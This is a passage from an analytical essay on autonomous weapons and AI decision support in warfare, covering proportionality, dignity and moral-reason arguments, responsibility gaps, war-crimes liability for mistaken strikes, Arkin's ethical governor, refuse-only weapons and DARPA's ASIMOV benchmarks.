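Arkin's practical conclusions are more cautious than the argument suggests. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he expects machines to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations, and "not soon and not easily". He also supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards. His argument is therefore a better case for research than for using such weapons now. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022),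 published on the Blog of the APA, takes a similar position. It opposes a ban for now but does not claim that using the weapons would be right overall.

### Proportionality and the limits of numbers

Three philosophers, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, have argued that some of a machine's moral failings would remain however good its sensors became. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that they distinguish empirical, moral and practical mistakes. In the command-post example, mistaking a clinic for the post would be an empirical mistake. Accepting far too many deaths would be a moral one, and firing after the street had filled with people would be a practical one. Purves and his co-authors concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Their argument about moral mistakes is short:

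1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write that judgement down as a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do this, because any set of rules will eventually meet a case in which following it is clearly wrong.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Philosophical Disquisitions replies that machine learning undermines the first premise, because a system can infer its own principles from examples. This reply is stronger now than in 2015, since large language models discuss moral cases without programmers writing the rules for them. But learning from examples does not guarantee sound or even stable judgement. In the simulations described earlier, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option in one run and a conventional one in the next.

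A related argument applies to the law of proportionality. Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, is concerned mainly with decision support systems:

1. Whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on the circumstances, and no fixed rate of exchange exists between deaths and military gains.
2. Decision support systems turn those circumstances into numbers and tend to leave out what they cannot measure.
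3. Commanders who rely on the numbers may stop making the wider judgement themselves.
4. Heavy reliance on such systems therefore threatens the judgement that the law requires, and may make civilian deaths seem normal.

Dorsey traces this problem to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores relied on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports, and gave a poor picture of what was happening. A newer concern is anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls later judgements towards it. If software predicts four deaths and a shelter next door then fills with families, the commander may raise the estimate too little.

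One reply is that people also apply rough numbers. Commanders set non-combatant casualty values long before today's AI tools existed. Even a commander who refuses to state a figure, but accepts four deaths for one command post and rejects ten for an identical one, has set a limit between four and ten. Writing the numbers down at least lets others see these limits, and they could find that one headquarters accepts twice as many deaths as another for the same kind of target.

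This answers the claim that numbers have no place in these decisions, but Dorsey worries mostly about what happens when commanders consider nothing else. A count of deaths does not include displacement, mental injury or lost livelihoods. Dorsey therefore wants commanders to train by comparing the harm planners expected in past attacks with the harm that followed, instead of learning fixed thresholds.

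The claim that machines could never make the judgement is less certain. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) reports Taylor Woodcock's conclusion that decision support systems "currently" lack the capacity for it. Dorsey goes further, saying they will always lack the necessary flexibility, partly because studies show that language models miss subtle meanings in context. Those studies cover particular models, and later models may do better.

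A harder problem is that there are no known correct answers to check a machine's moral judgements against. Engineers could train a model to predict what civilian harm experienced commanders would call excessive, but it would copy their standard, including any undue tolerance for civilian deaths. No accuracy test could show whether that standard was right. Human commanders have no correct answers to check against either, so the law compares their decisions with what a reasonable commander would have concluded and holds a person responsible for them.

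### Killing by algorithm and human dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro and the late Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, both objected to machines deciding to kill people, however accurately they did so. Their view is often called the dignity argument:

1. Killing is compatible with human dignity only if someone who understands the value of a life has considered whether to take it.
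2. An autonomous weapon handles a person as data that either match a target description or do not.
3. Nobody, therefore, considers the life of the particular person whom the weapon selects.
4. Killing by autonomous weapon therefore violates human dignity, even when the target is lawful.

An obvious reply is that victims are no better off when a human decides to kill them. A missile does the same damage whether an officer or a program chose the target, and the officer may have acted out of hatred. Existing weapons also fail to meet the requirement in the first premise. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider each person in it, but few people think this makes artillery wrong in itself.

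Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that dignity concerns how people treat someone, regardless of what that person experiences. If a court convicts a guilty defendant by tossing a coin, the sentence may be the same as after a proper trial, but the defendant still has grounds for complaint. The comparison is limited because soldiers in battle do not give their enemies a hearing either.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) looks for a firmer objection to autonomous weapons in the relationship between attacker and target. He argues that even in war an attacker must recognise the enemy as a person, which a machine cannot do. He concludes that the other criticisms he reviews do not show that autonomous weapons are unethical in every role, although he thinks their use against insurgents or urban infantry is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?*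 (2016), he defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins find this argument unconvincing as it stands. They point out that poison gas and napalm are cruel to their victims, but an autonomous weapon need not cause any extra suffering. If it were much better than soldiers at sparing civilians, using it might even show more respect for human life.

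They propose a different explanation of why many people find such weapons repugnant. On their account, people who join an armed force permit enemy soldiers to kill them, and enemy soldiers do the same. Each side gives this permission only to beings who can understand the value of human life. A commander cannot pass the permission on to a machine, so sending a machine to kill enemy soldiers breaks the agreement.

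This argument explains why a remotely piloted drone might be acceptable when an autonomous one is not. But it depends on the disputed view that soldiers on both sides have equal rights to kill each other, and it is harder to apply to conscripts. If the permission rests on an understanding among soldiers, that understanding might change as autonomous weapons become common. Civilians never gave anyone permission to kill them, so in their case the argument provides no special reason to prefer human attackers. Skerker and colleagues do not claim that their objection outweighs the lives such weapons might save.

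### Acting for moral reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine would be the wrong kind of agent to kill, even if it always picked the right targets:

1. Those who kill in war must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. It is therefore wrong to let them decide whom to kill.

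Some writers compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule but doesn't care about the moral reasons behind it. Many people would object to an army of such soldiers even if its conduct were flawless.

Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped originate the argument, acknowledge that it "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act for bad ones either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) uses this point to defend autonomous weapons. It argues that if the choice depends only on reasons for acting, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops who sometimes will, and only ideal soldiers would be better. James Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) also rejects the argument as unsound.

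Another possible reply is that the commander who sends the weapon does have reasons. If the commander's aim is to stop an attack on a town, the weapon may not need an aim of its own. But the commander may know only that the weapon will attack a certain type of vehicle, and so cannot have a reason for killing the particular people inside.

Philosophical Disquisitions uses an invented comparison to test how much acting for good reasons matters. A conscientious soldier picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no moral understanding does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, preferring the soldier would mean 200 wrong targets instead of 50. It would be hard to justify the additional 150 to their families by saying that the soldier had good intentions. But the machine's advantage would vanish if its speed led an army to attack four times as often. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser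 accept that a large enough advantage could outweigh their objection, so their argument does not support an absolute ban.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend such weapons without relying on adding up lives in this way. They argue that using them can be permissible even under a theory that forbids trading one person's rights against benefits to others.

### Human judgement under pressure

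In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos recalls an incident that illustrates both the case for human judgement and its weaknesses. In August 2009, his platoon had been in a firefight for twenty hours in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

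Ramos nevertheless opposes letting machines make such decisions in close ground combat. He thinks a system that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he believes only a person can weigh intent and context. A child crouching by a road, for instance, might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

Ramos's own mistake is awkward evidence for this view. He was an experienced leader with several sources of information that agreed, and he still got it wrong. A tired platoon expecting an attack seems vulnerable to the scenario fulfilment that Arkin describes, but a machine working from the same reports might have made the same decision. The account is better evidence for adding an independent check than for leaving the decision to either a person or a machine. Ramos also immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for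 it, which a machine could not have done.

An AI system is opaque if its users cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that an experienced officer can still use such a system responsibly by learning its limits and how it tends to behave, much as an animal handler comes to know an animal. They also think that people notice moral considerations nobody thought to program. In their example, someone who sees an enemy soldier bathing or enjoying the sun may hesitate to shoot, even though the soldier is a lawful target.

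Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource because fatigue and stress use it up. A commander should normally avoid opaque systems, but may delegate some tasks if making every decision personally would leave too little judgement for the important ones. During a large attack, for example, the commander might let a system intercept incoming missiles and drones by itself.

This is a sensible reason for limited delegation, but the proposed test is difficult to apply. Wood and Rebera say that someone who delegated correctly should finish the day with almost no judgement left, which leaves nothing for a surprise in the last hour. Exhausted people may also misjudge how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera suggest that superiors should take the decision away from officers who cannot assess their own limits, but those superiors may be just as tired.

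### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned that automation could weaken soldiers' moral skills, much as relying on a calculator can weaken arithmetic. Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. People become good at moral decisions in war by making them and learning from the results.
2. Machines that make these decisions, or recommend answers, take away some of that practice.
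3. Less practised soldiers judge worse, including when they supervise machines.
4. Delegation therefore erodes the skill on which safe delegation depends.

There is some evidence of deskilling in medicine. Dorsey cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support. But detecting cancer is a factual task, and the study does not show that people's values or moral sensitivity decline in the same way.

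The natural reply is that armed forces can train skills they rarely use, as pilots do in simulators. Wood and Rebera add that soldiers would keep practising if they used opaque systems only when necessary, though they admit there is no sure way to protect a narrow skill that people always delegate first. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue elsewhere that military virtues still matter in technological warfare, and point to the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. But those pilots still make many decisions themselves, so their conduct is weak evidence about soldiers who would leave the decisions to a machine.

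Moral training is harder to design than flight training. A simulator shows a pilot immediately that the plane has crashed, while instructors may disagree about whether a trainee accepted too many deaths. Discussing real cases could still teach trainees to notice what they missed and to defend their choices.

### Better technology and decision support

The objections differ in whether better technology could answer them and in how far they apply when a person formally decides:

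| Objection | Could better technology answer it? | Does it apply to decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines confuse civilians with fighters | Yes, in principle | Yes, if the operator misses the error |
| Proportionality requires qualitative judgement | Partly, but no test can settle which standard is right | Yes, if numbers replace the commander's own judgement |
| Killing by algorithm violates dignity | Only if machines could understand the value of a life | Only if human approval is an empty formality |
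| Machines cannot act for moral reasons | Only if machines could have reasons of their own | Only if the person has no reason beyond the machine's advice |
| Reliance on machines erodes moral skill | No, and more reliable machines may make it worse | Yes |

A Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows why the first of these questions matters. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the drones were operating without human control and had learned to target fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing three. Better navigation might have saved them. But Moffett also argues that the human decision to treat every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime, and better navigation would only have helped the drones carry it out more reliably.

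The two sides disagree less in practice than their principles suggest. Arkin wants to begin with narrow situations, of which Wood and Rebera give incoming missiles as an example. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. The two sides disagree most about places where fighters and civilians mix.

When AI supports a human decision, the dignity and moral-reasons arguments depend on what the person does before approving an attack. Marijan (2026), in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that fast recommendations can make human judgement "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male, as some reportedly did in Gaza, has hardly considered whether to take that person's life. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz,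 cites the philosopher Günther Anders's related fear that people inside large technical systems could contribute "like screws in a machine" to acts they would never approve if they could imagine the results.

In the command-post example, suppose the software reports a confidence of 0.8, predicts four civilian deaths and recommends a strike. One commander reads the screen and approves. Another asks what the six civilians are doing, learns from drone footage that they are waiting for a bus, and delays the strike until they have left. Both attacks would count as human decisions, but only the second commander gave the civilians the consideration they are owed under the dignity argument.

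Better software might have noticed the bus stop and suggested waiting, which would have protected the civilians better than the first commander did. But if the bus never came, someone would still have to decide whether destroying the command post was worth four lives.

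## Who is responsible when people and machines decide together

Suppose the commander in the command-post example approves the strike, the building turns out to be a clinic, and four civilians die. A developer built the software, an analyst supplied its data, an operator passed on its recommendation, and the commander gave the order, so each can point to someone else's part in the mistake. If none of them meets the usual conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

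### The usual conditions for blame

People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened, knew or should have known the important facts, and either intended the harm or was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person would have been. AI can make each of these conditions harder to meet.

An operator can reject a target but usually cannot change how the software scores buildings or which ones it shows first. If a review lasts only seconds, even the power to reject a target gives little control, because the operator has no time to find a reason to reject it.

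Developers also have limited knowledge of how a system will behave. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the paper that introduced the term, Andreas Matthias explains that a neural network stores what it has learned across its connections rather than in a list that engineers can read. They can only run test cases and observe the results, so they may be unable to predict which clinics the system will mistake for command posts.

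Negligence is harder to establish when many people each contribute a little. An analyst may expect the operator to check the age of the data, while the operator assumes the analyst already has. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that this "problem of many hands" is older than AI, since government departments and companies can also cause harm that seems to be no individual's fault.

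The strike on the school in Minab may be an example. In *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Erfan relays a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite the headline, the review reportedly found several causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to Bloomberg. These second-hand reports give software a larger role than Albergotti's sources did in March.

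### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently because of a defect, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts this arrangement, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour.

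Matthias gives the example of a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to do so, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which it cannot justly blame anyone.

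The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in the field. If developers freeze a targeting model before delivery, they can test the exact version that soldiers will use, though not in every situation.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict every choice of a machine built to make its own. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. But if the aircraft selects its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the commander for a choice they did not control. He also argues that punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

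Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, partly because families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a time. But he sees a version of it in decision support, such as when a fighter pilot relies on software to identify aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the software is wrong.

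Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that blame is only one of four things that can go missing. The clinic strike could involve all of them:

| Gap | What is missing | In the clinic strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | The operator cannot tell the commander why the software flagged the building |
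| Public accountability | An explanation that officials owe the public | The army cannot explain the error because a contractor keeps the model secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The developer regards civilian safety as the army's concern |

Separating them is useful because a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, software that explains its recommendations might let the operator answer the commander's questions, but the public would still learn nothing if the army classified the explanation.

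### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on an operator who had little control over the automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this operator to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, by taking the blame, protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on "human error". The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading instruments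 and managers had skimped on testing valves.

An officer who approves a machine's target is in a similar position, because the approval is the most visible human act in the chain. However, Elish relies on case histories, which cannot show how often people shift blame onto operators. An experiment could describe the same mistaken strike with different amounts of machine involvement and ask participants to divide the blame. In military practice, the more common outcome may be that hardly anyone is punished. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that the US Defense Department has disciplined personnel for only a few mistaken strikes.

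### Replies to the gap argument

Many critics of the gap argument reply that whoever deploys an unpredictable system is answerable for it. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are not fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller think this comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, just as someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible for the crash. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes misidentifies civilians cannot escape blame by saying that the weapon chose the target.

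This reply is convincing when the commander knows the risks, but less so if the manufacturer has hidden them. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine's actions in advance. This might encourage that person to demand better testing, but it would not give them more control over the machine, so they could become a volunteer scapegoat.

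Simpson and Müller also propose giving people duties before anything goes wrong. For example, an engineer must build a bridge to a required standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses, investigators can ask who failed their duty. The required reliability, which Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level, is set by weighing the cost of making the bridge stronger against the harm if it fails.

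For some technologies, a single failure reveals little about whether the system meets its required standard. If a regulator allows a targeting system to misidentify a site as a command post once per 100 recommendations, one bombed clinic does not prove that the system exceeded that rate. But 30 such errors in 1,000 recommendations would be three times the permitted rate.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes regulators can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges, which is the point in dispute. Armed forces also have weaker outside checks than companies. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that companies face regulators, lawsuits and customers who can leave, while a military chooses its AI's training data and is largely insulated from civilian regulation. The people a targeting system endangers also usually have no say in its tolerance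 level.

Finally, some accidents have no culprit. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons will cause some deaths of this kind. The clinic strike would be comparable only if reasonable checks could not have revealed the clinic. By contrast, Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” In War*, find significant evidence that some predictable, recurring mistakes are criminally culpable.

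### Why a mistaken strike is seldom a war crime

An attack can break the law of war without being a war crime. Rona's example of a minor breach is refusing to let prisoners of war have musical instruments. Bombing a clinic by mistake is far more serious, but whether it is a war crime still depends partly on what the attackers believed.

If they honestly mistook the clinic for a command post, they did not deliberately attack civilians, so they probably did not breach the duty of distinction. They may well have breached the duty to take precautions by failing to verify the target. But the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, does not list this failure as a war crime because its drafters considered the standard too vague for criminal punishment.

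Recklessness could change the result. A negligent officer fails to notice a risk that a reasonable officer would have noticed, whereas a reckless one sees a serious and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. For example, an officer who overlooks the date on a ten-year-old record might be negligent, but one who reads a warning about that date, has time to check and orders the strike without checking could be reckless.

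Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make an attack on civilians a war crime. According to Kumar, the Red Cross and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia count reckless attacks on civilians as wilful, while the US military generally reads "willfully" as meaning deliberately. More than 100 US-based experts said in April 2026 that the Minab strike probably broke international law and could also be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

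Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. In Minab, she argues, the failures were so apparent that it would be difficult to deny both. But an error that looks obvious afterwards may not have been obvious to the person who made it. Proof that a particular officer dismissed a warning would be much stronger evidence.

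National law offers other routes to prosecution. Rona argues that failing to take precautions can be a war crime under US law, which incorporates a 1907 rule requiring "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. That rule lists hospitals but not schools, so it would apply more easily to the clinic than to the school. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) considers neglect of duty under US military law a more realistic charge than a war crime, because prosecutors would not have to prove intent to hit a school.

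Even these charges seem unlikely, judging by precedent. Hathaway and Khan recount that American forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 staff and patients. According to Kumar, the US military found that some personnel had not followed the rules, but it imposed minimal discipline and said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

### Command responsibility and state responsibility

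Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if the superiors knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine therefore applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake usually hasn't committed one, so the doctrine may not apply to the clinic strike. Commanders are still liable for their own unlawful orders. Rona thinks the people who set the policies behind the Minab strike are more exposed to prosecution than those who carried it out. Subordinates who follow orders are generally liable only if they knew the orders were unlawful or if this was obvious.

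A state is responsible for breaches of international law by its armed forces and owes reparation, such as compensation, even when no individual is guilty. This is especially important for autonomous weapons. Crootof (2016) observes in *War Torts* that such a weapon could destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody would be criminally liable under existing international law. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests that states could treat some future systems much like organs of the state, so that a system's conduct would count as the state's own.

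There must still be a breach, and what people knew can affect whether there was one, because the duty to take precautions covers only feasible steps. Enforcement is also weak. Rona thinks neither individuals nor the United States is likely to be held to account for Minab. Kumar adds that the United States often pays victims without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to meet international standards for reparation.

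### Who answers for the clinic strike

The outcome of the clinic strike does not by itself show who is responsible. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the software often mistakes clinics with radio masts for command posts. If the developer reported this to the army, the company has a good defence, and the officials who bought the system and approved its use must explain what they did about the warning. If the developer concealed the result, the company bears much of the blame.

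An analyst who loads two-year-old imagery is excusable if nothing newer exists, but probably negligent if last week's images are available on the same network. Bo argues that failing to configure a targeting platform to use recent data can itself breach the duty to take precautions.

The operator had two minutes to review a label and a score of 0.8, and saw no date. Blaming the operator for the deaths would make the operator a moral crumple zone. The case against the operator is stronger if the screen displayed a warning and the operator dismissed it to meet a quota, although whoever set the quota would share the blame.

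The commander had an hour and could have sent another drone, which might have filmed patients at the door. Ordering the strike without that check probably breached the duty to take precautions, unless the drone was needed elsewhere or waiting would have endangered troops. If the commander also knew that the imagery was old and that the software confused clinics with command posts, prosecutors could argue recklessness.

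The state is responsible for any breach by the analyst, the operator or the commander, even if investigators cannot work out which of them made the decisive error. Blaming one person does not make the others less responsible. The commander can be fully to blame for skipping the drone flight, and the analyst can be fully to blame for using old images.

### Records for a later inquiry

An inquiry could distinguish between these versions of events only if the army had kept the right records:

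- the exact version of the model, its settings and the test results that its users received
- the data behind the recommendation, with the date and source of each item
- what each person's screen displayed, including any warnings, and who dismissed them
- how long each person spent on the target, what other sources they checked and why they approved it
- the orders, deadlines and staffing levels under which they worked
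- earlier errors by the same system, and the total number of recommendations it had made.

A saved copy of the model matters because, as Matthias explains, engineers cannot simply read what a neural network has learned. Investigators could, for example, run the saved copy on newer images and see whether it still classified the clinic as a command post. If the army had retrained the model and deleted the old version, investigators could not run such tests reliably.

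A log that recorded only the operator's approval could do harm, because it would show the last human act without the misleading information that led to it. Investigators also need records of omissions. Kumar asks whether American forces had put the school in Minab on a "no strike" list of protected places and, if so, why nobody consulted it.

Bo suggests that better decision logs, including audit trails secured with blockchain, could help investigators. Blockchain can make later changes to a record easier to detect, but it cannot ensure that the original entry was true or that outsiders will see the record. Egypt Independent reports that the Pentagon assigned the Minab inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, but the findings remain unpublished.

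## Building ethical limits into machines and testing for them

Good records help investigators only after an attack. Some engineers have tried to prevent unlawful attacks by programming limits into the weapon itself. The Pentagon has also paid researchers to find ways to test, before deployment, how well an autonomous weapon behaves.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of the best-known early design, the ethical governor, in the late 2000s. Arkin argued that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers, and the governor was an attempt to show how. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

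Programmers first translate the rules into two kinds of logical statement. A prohibition describes a situation in which the machine must not use force, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". An obligation describes one in which orders require force, such as "an enemy convoy is inside the approved area". If *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₘ the obligations, the governor permits an attack only when

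(*O*₁ or *O*₂ or … or *O*ₘ) and not (*P*₁ or *P*₂ or … or *P*ₙ).

A single prohibition blocks an attack, and the machine also holds fire if no rule applies. An attack must therefore be both lawful and of a kind that people have ordered for the mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that requiring such an order makes it easier to trace who is responsible.

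If the attack passes this test, the software estimates the collateral damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would do the least damage without breaking a prohibition. If the damage would still be too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon, and if none is acceptable, it cancels the attack. A table sets the damage allowed at each level of importance, with none allowed at level 1, the lowest, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5.

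Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in two simulated drone missions. The first was based on a 2006 case in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because strikes near cultural sites were prohibited. In the second, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would damage either building, and chose one that might kill the people in the taxi.

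The taxi case shows that the governor applies human judgements of proportionality rather than making its own. People had already decided how important the convoy was and how much harm that could justify. The figures in the table were hypothetical, and someone would have to choose the figures for a real version.

The governor also depends on correct perception, which Arkin's team acknowledged was a major assumption. In the clinic strike, the software labelled a clinic as a command post with a score of 0.8. If the mission's threshold were 0.75, the governor would treat the building as a command post and would not apply the prohibition on attacking medical sites, because nothing in its data would describe a medical site. If the governor also had an obligation to attack command posts, it would permit an attack that its rules were meant to prevent.

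### The responsibility adviser and operator overrides

Arkin and his colleagues also designed a responsibility adviser, a program that shows people what responsibility they are accepting before they deploy the weapon. The operator logs in, and the software checks their authority and the date of their training. After choosing a mission, the operator reads each obligation in plain language, along with similar past cases, and confirms each one separately. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since their training, then types their name to accept responsibility.

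During the mission, people can override the governor in either direction. One operator can stop an attack at once with what Arkin, speaking to Communications of the ACM, called "a big red button". Ordering an attack that the governor has forbidden is deliberately harder. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must authorise it with separate codes. The operator must also tick off each rule that the attack would break, and the system immediately notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override for forbidden attacks, so that the machine can err only by not firing.

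The formula for overrides has a weakness because an override reverses the governor's output, whatever it is. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an attack and leaves it on. If the governor then detects an ambulance and withdraws permission to fire, the override would turn "do not fire" into "fire". The two-person check should prevent this, but separate commands for stopping and firing would be safer.

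Arkin and colleagues present the responsibility adviser as an answer to Sparrow's claim that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. The adviser does make it clearer who accepted responsibility for what. But typing their name gives an operator no control over a fault in the weapon's perception, so the signature could make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they couldn't control.

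The published test was also very limited. An experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and confirmed that the program displayed the right rules in two scenarios. The test did not examine whether the warnings changed anyone's decision. An operator who has to tick the same boxes before every mission may stop reading them. Officials reportedly ignored software alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

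### Weapons that can only refuse

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, have proposed a much narrower ethical limit. A person still chooses the target and orders the attack, but the weapon checks for clear signs that the attack is forbidden, such as a red cross on a roof or a recognised signal of surrender, and aborts if it finds one. The software never has to decide whether someone is a fighter or how many deaths are acceptable.

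This proposal also depends on perception, but its mistakes are less dangerous than errors in the governor's perception, which can supply the reason to attack. If the weapon fails to see a red cross, it does what it would have done without the software, and if it sees one that is not there, it spares a lawful target.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned strikes would hit clearly marked hospitals by mistake. If the weapon's software recognises 80% of the hospital symbols and wrongly detects a symbol in 1% of the other strikes, it will save eight hospitals and cancel about ten lawful attacks. Most commanders would probably accept that trade-off. But the benefit would shrink if planners checked targets less carefully because they expected the weapon to catch their mistakes.

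The main limitation is that few civilians live or work under a protected symbol. Schools do not normally carry one, so this kind of weapon would probably not have spared the school in Minab unless its designers had also trained it to recognise playgrounds. An enemy could also paint red crosses on ammunition lorries. Scholz and Galliott consider such abuse and attempts to fool the software, but still think there is a moral duty to build these weapons. Humans would also need to be able to override some refusals, because a hospital can lose its protection, normally after a warning, if fighters use it to attack.

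### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

A military needs to know how an autonomous weapon behaves in difficult situations, whatever limits engineers build into it. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. It modeled these benchmarks on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is.

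The benchmarks had to cover the Pentagon's five AI principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations that December and stressed that the programme was not building weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks. A benchmark had to be able to measure 80% of the test cases in the first year and 95% in the second. Its "repeatability", defined as the share of trials in which it returns the correct level, had to reach 68% in the first year and 95% in the second. But DARPA's example counts only agreement. In that example, a benchmark that gives the same score to 30 out of 50 nearly identical cases has a repeatability of 60%. Matching scores can all be wrong, so someone would first have to establish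 the correct level independently to apply the definition.

### How REBAR calculates a score

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, describe one of the resulting benchmarks and a first trial of it. The software company Kitware leads the team under a contract worth $3.9 million, according to Kitware (2024). For their trial, the researchers broke the five principles down into things that a simulation can record:

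- 43 key attributes, such as object detection
- 121 behaviours, such as detecting the objects that matter for the task
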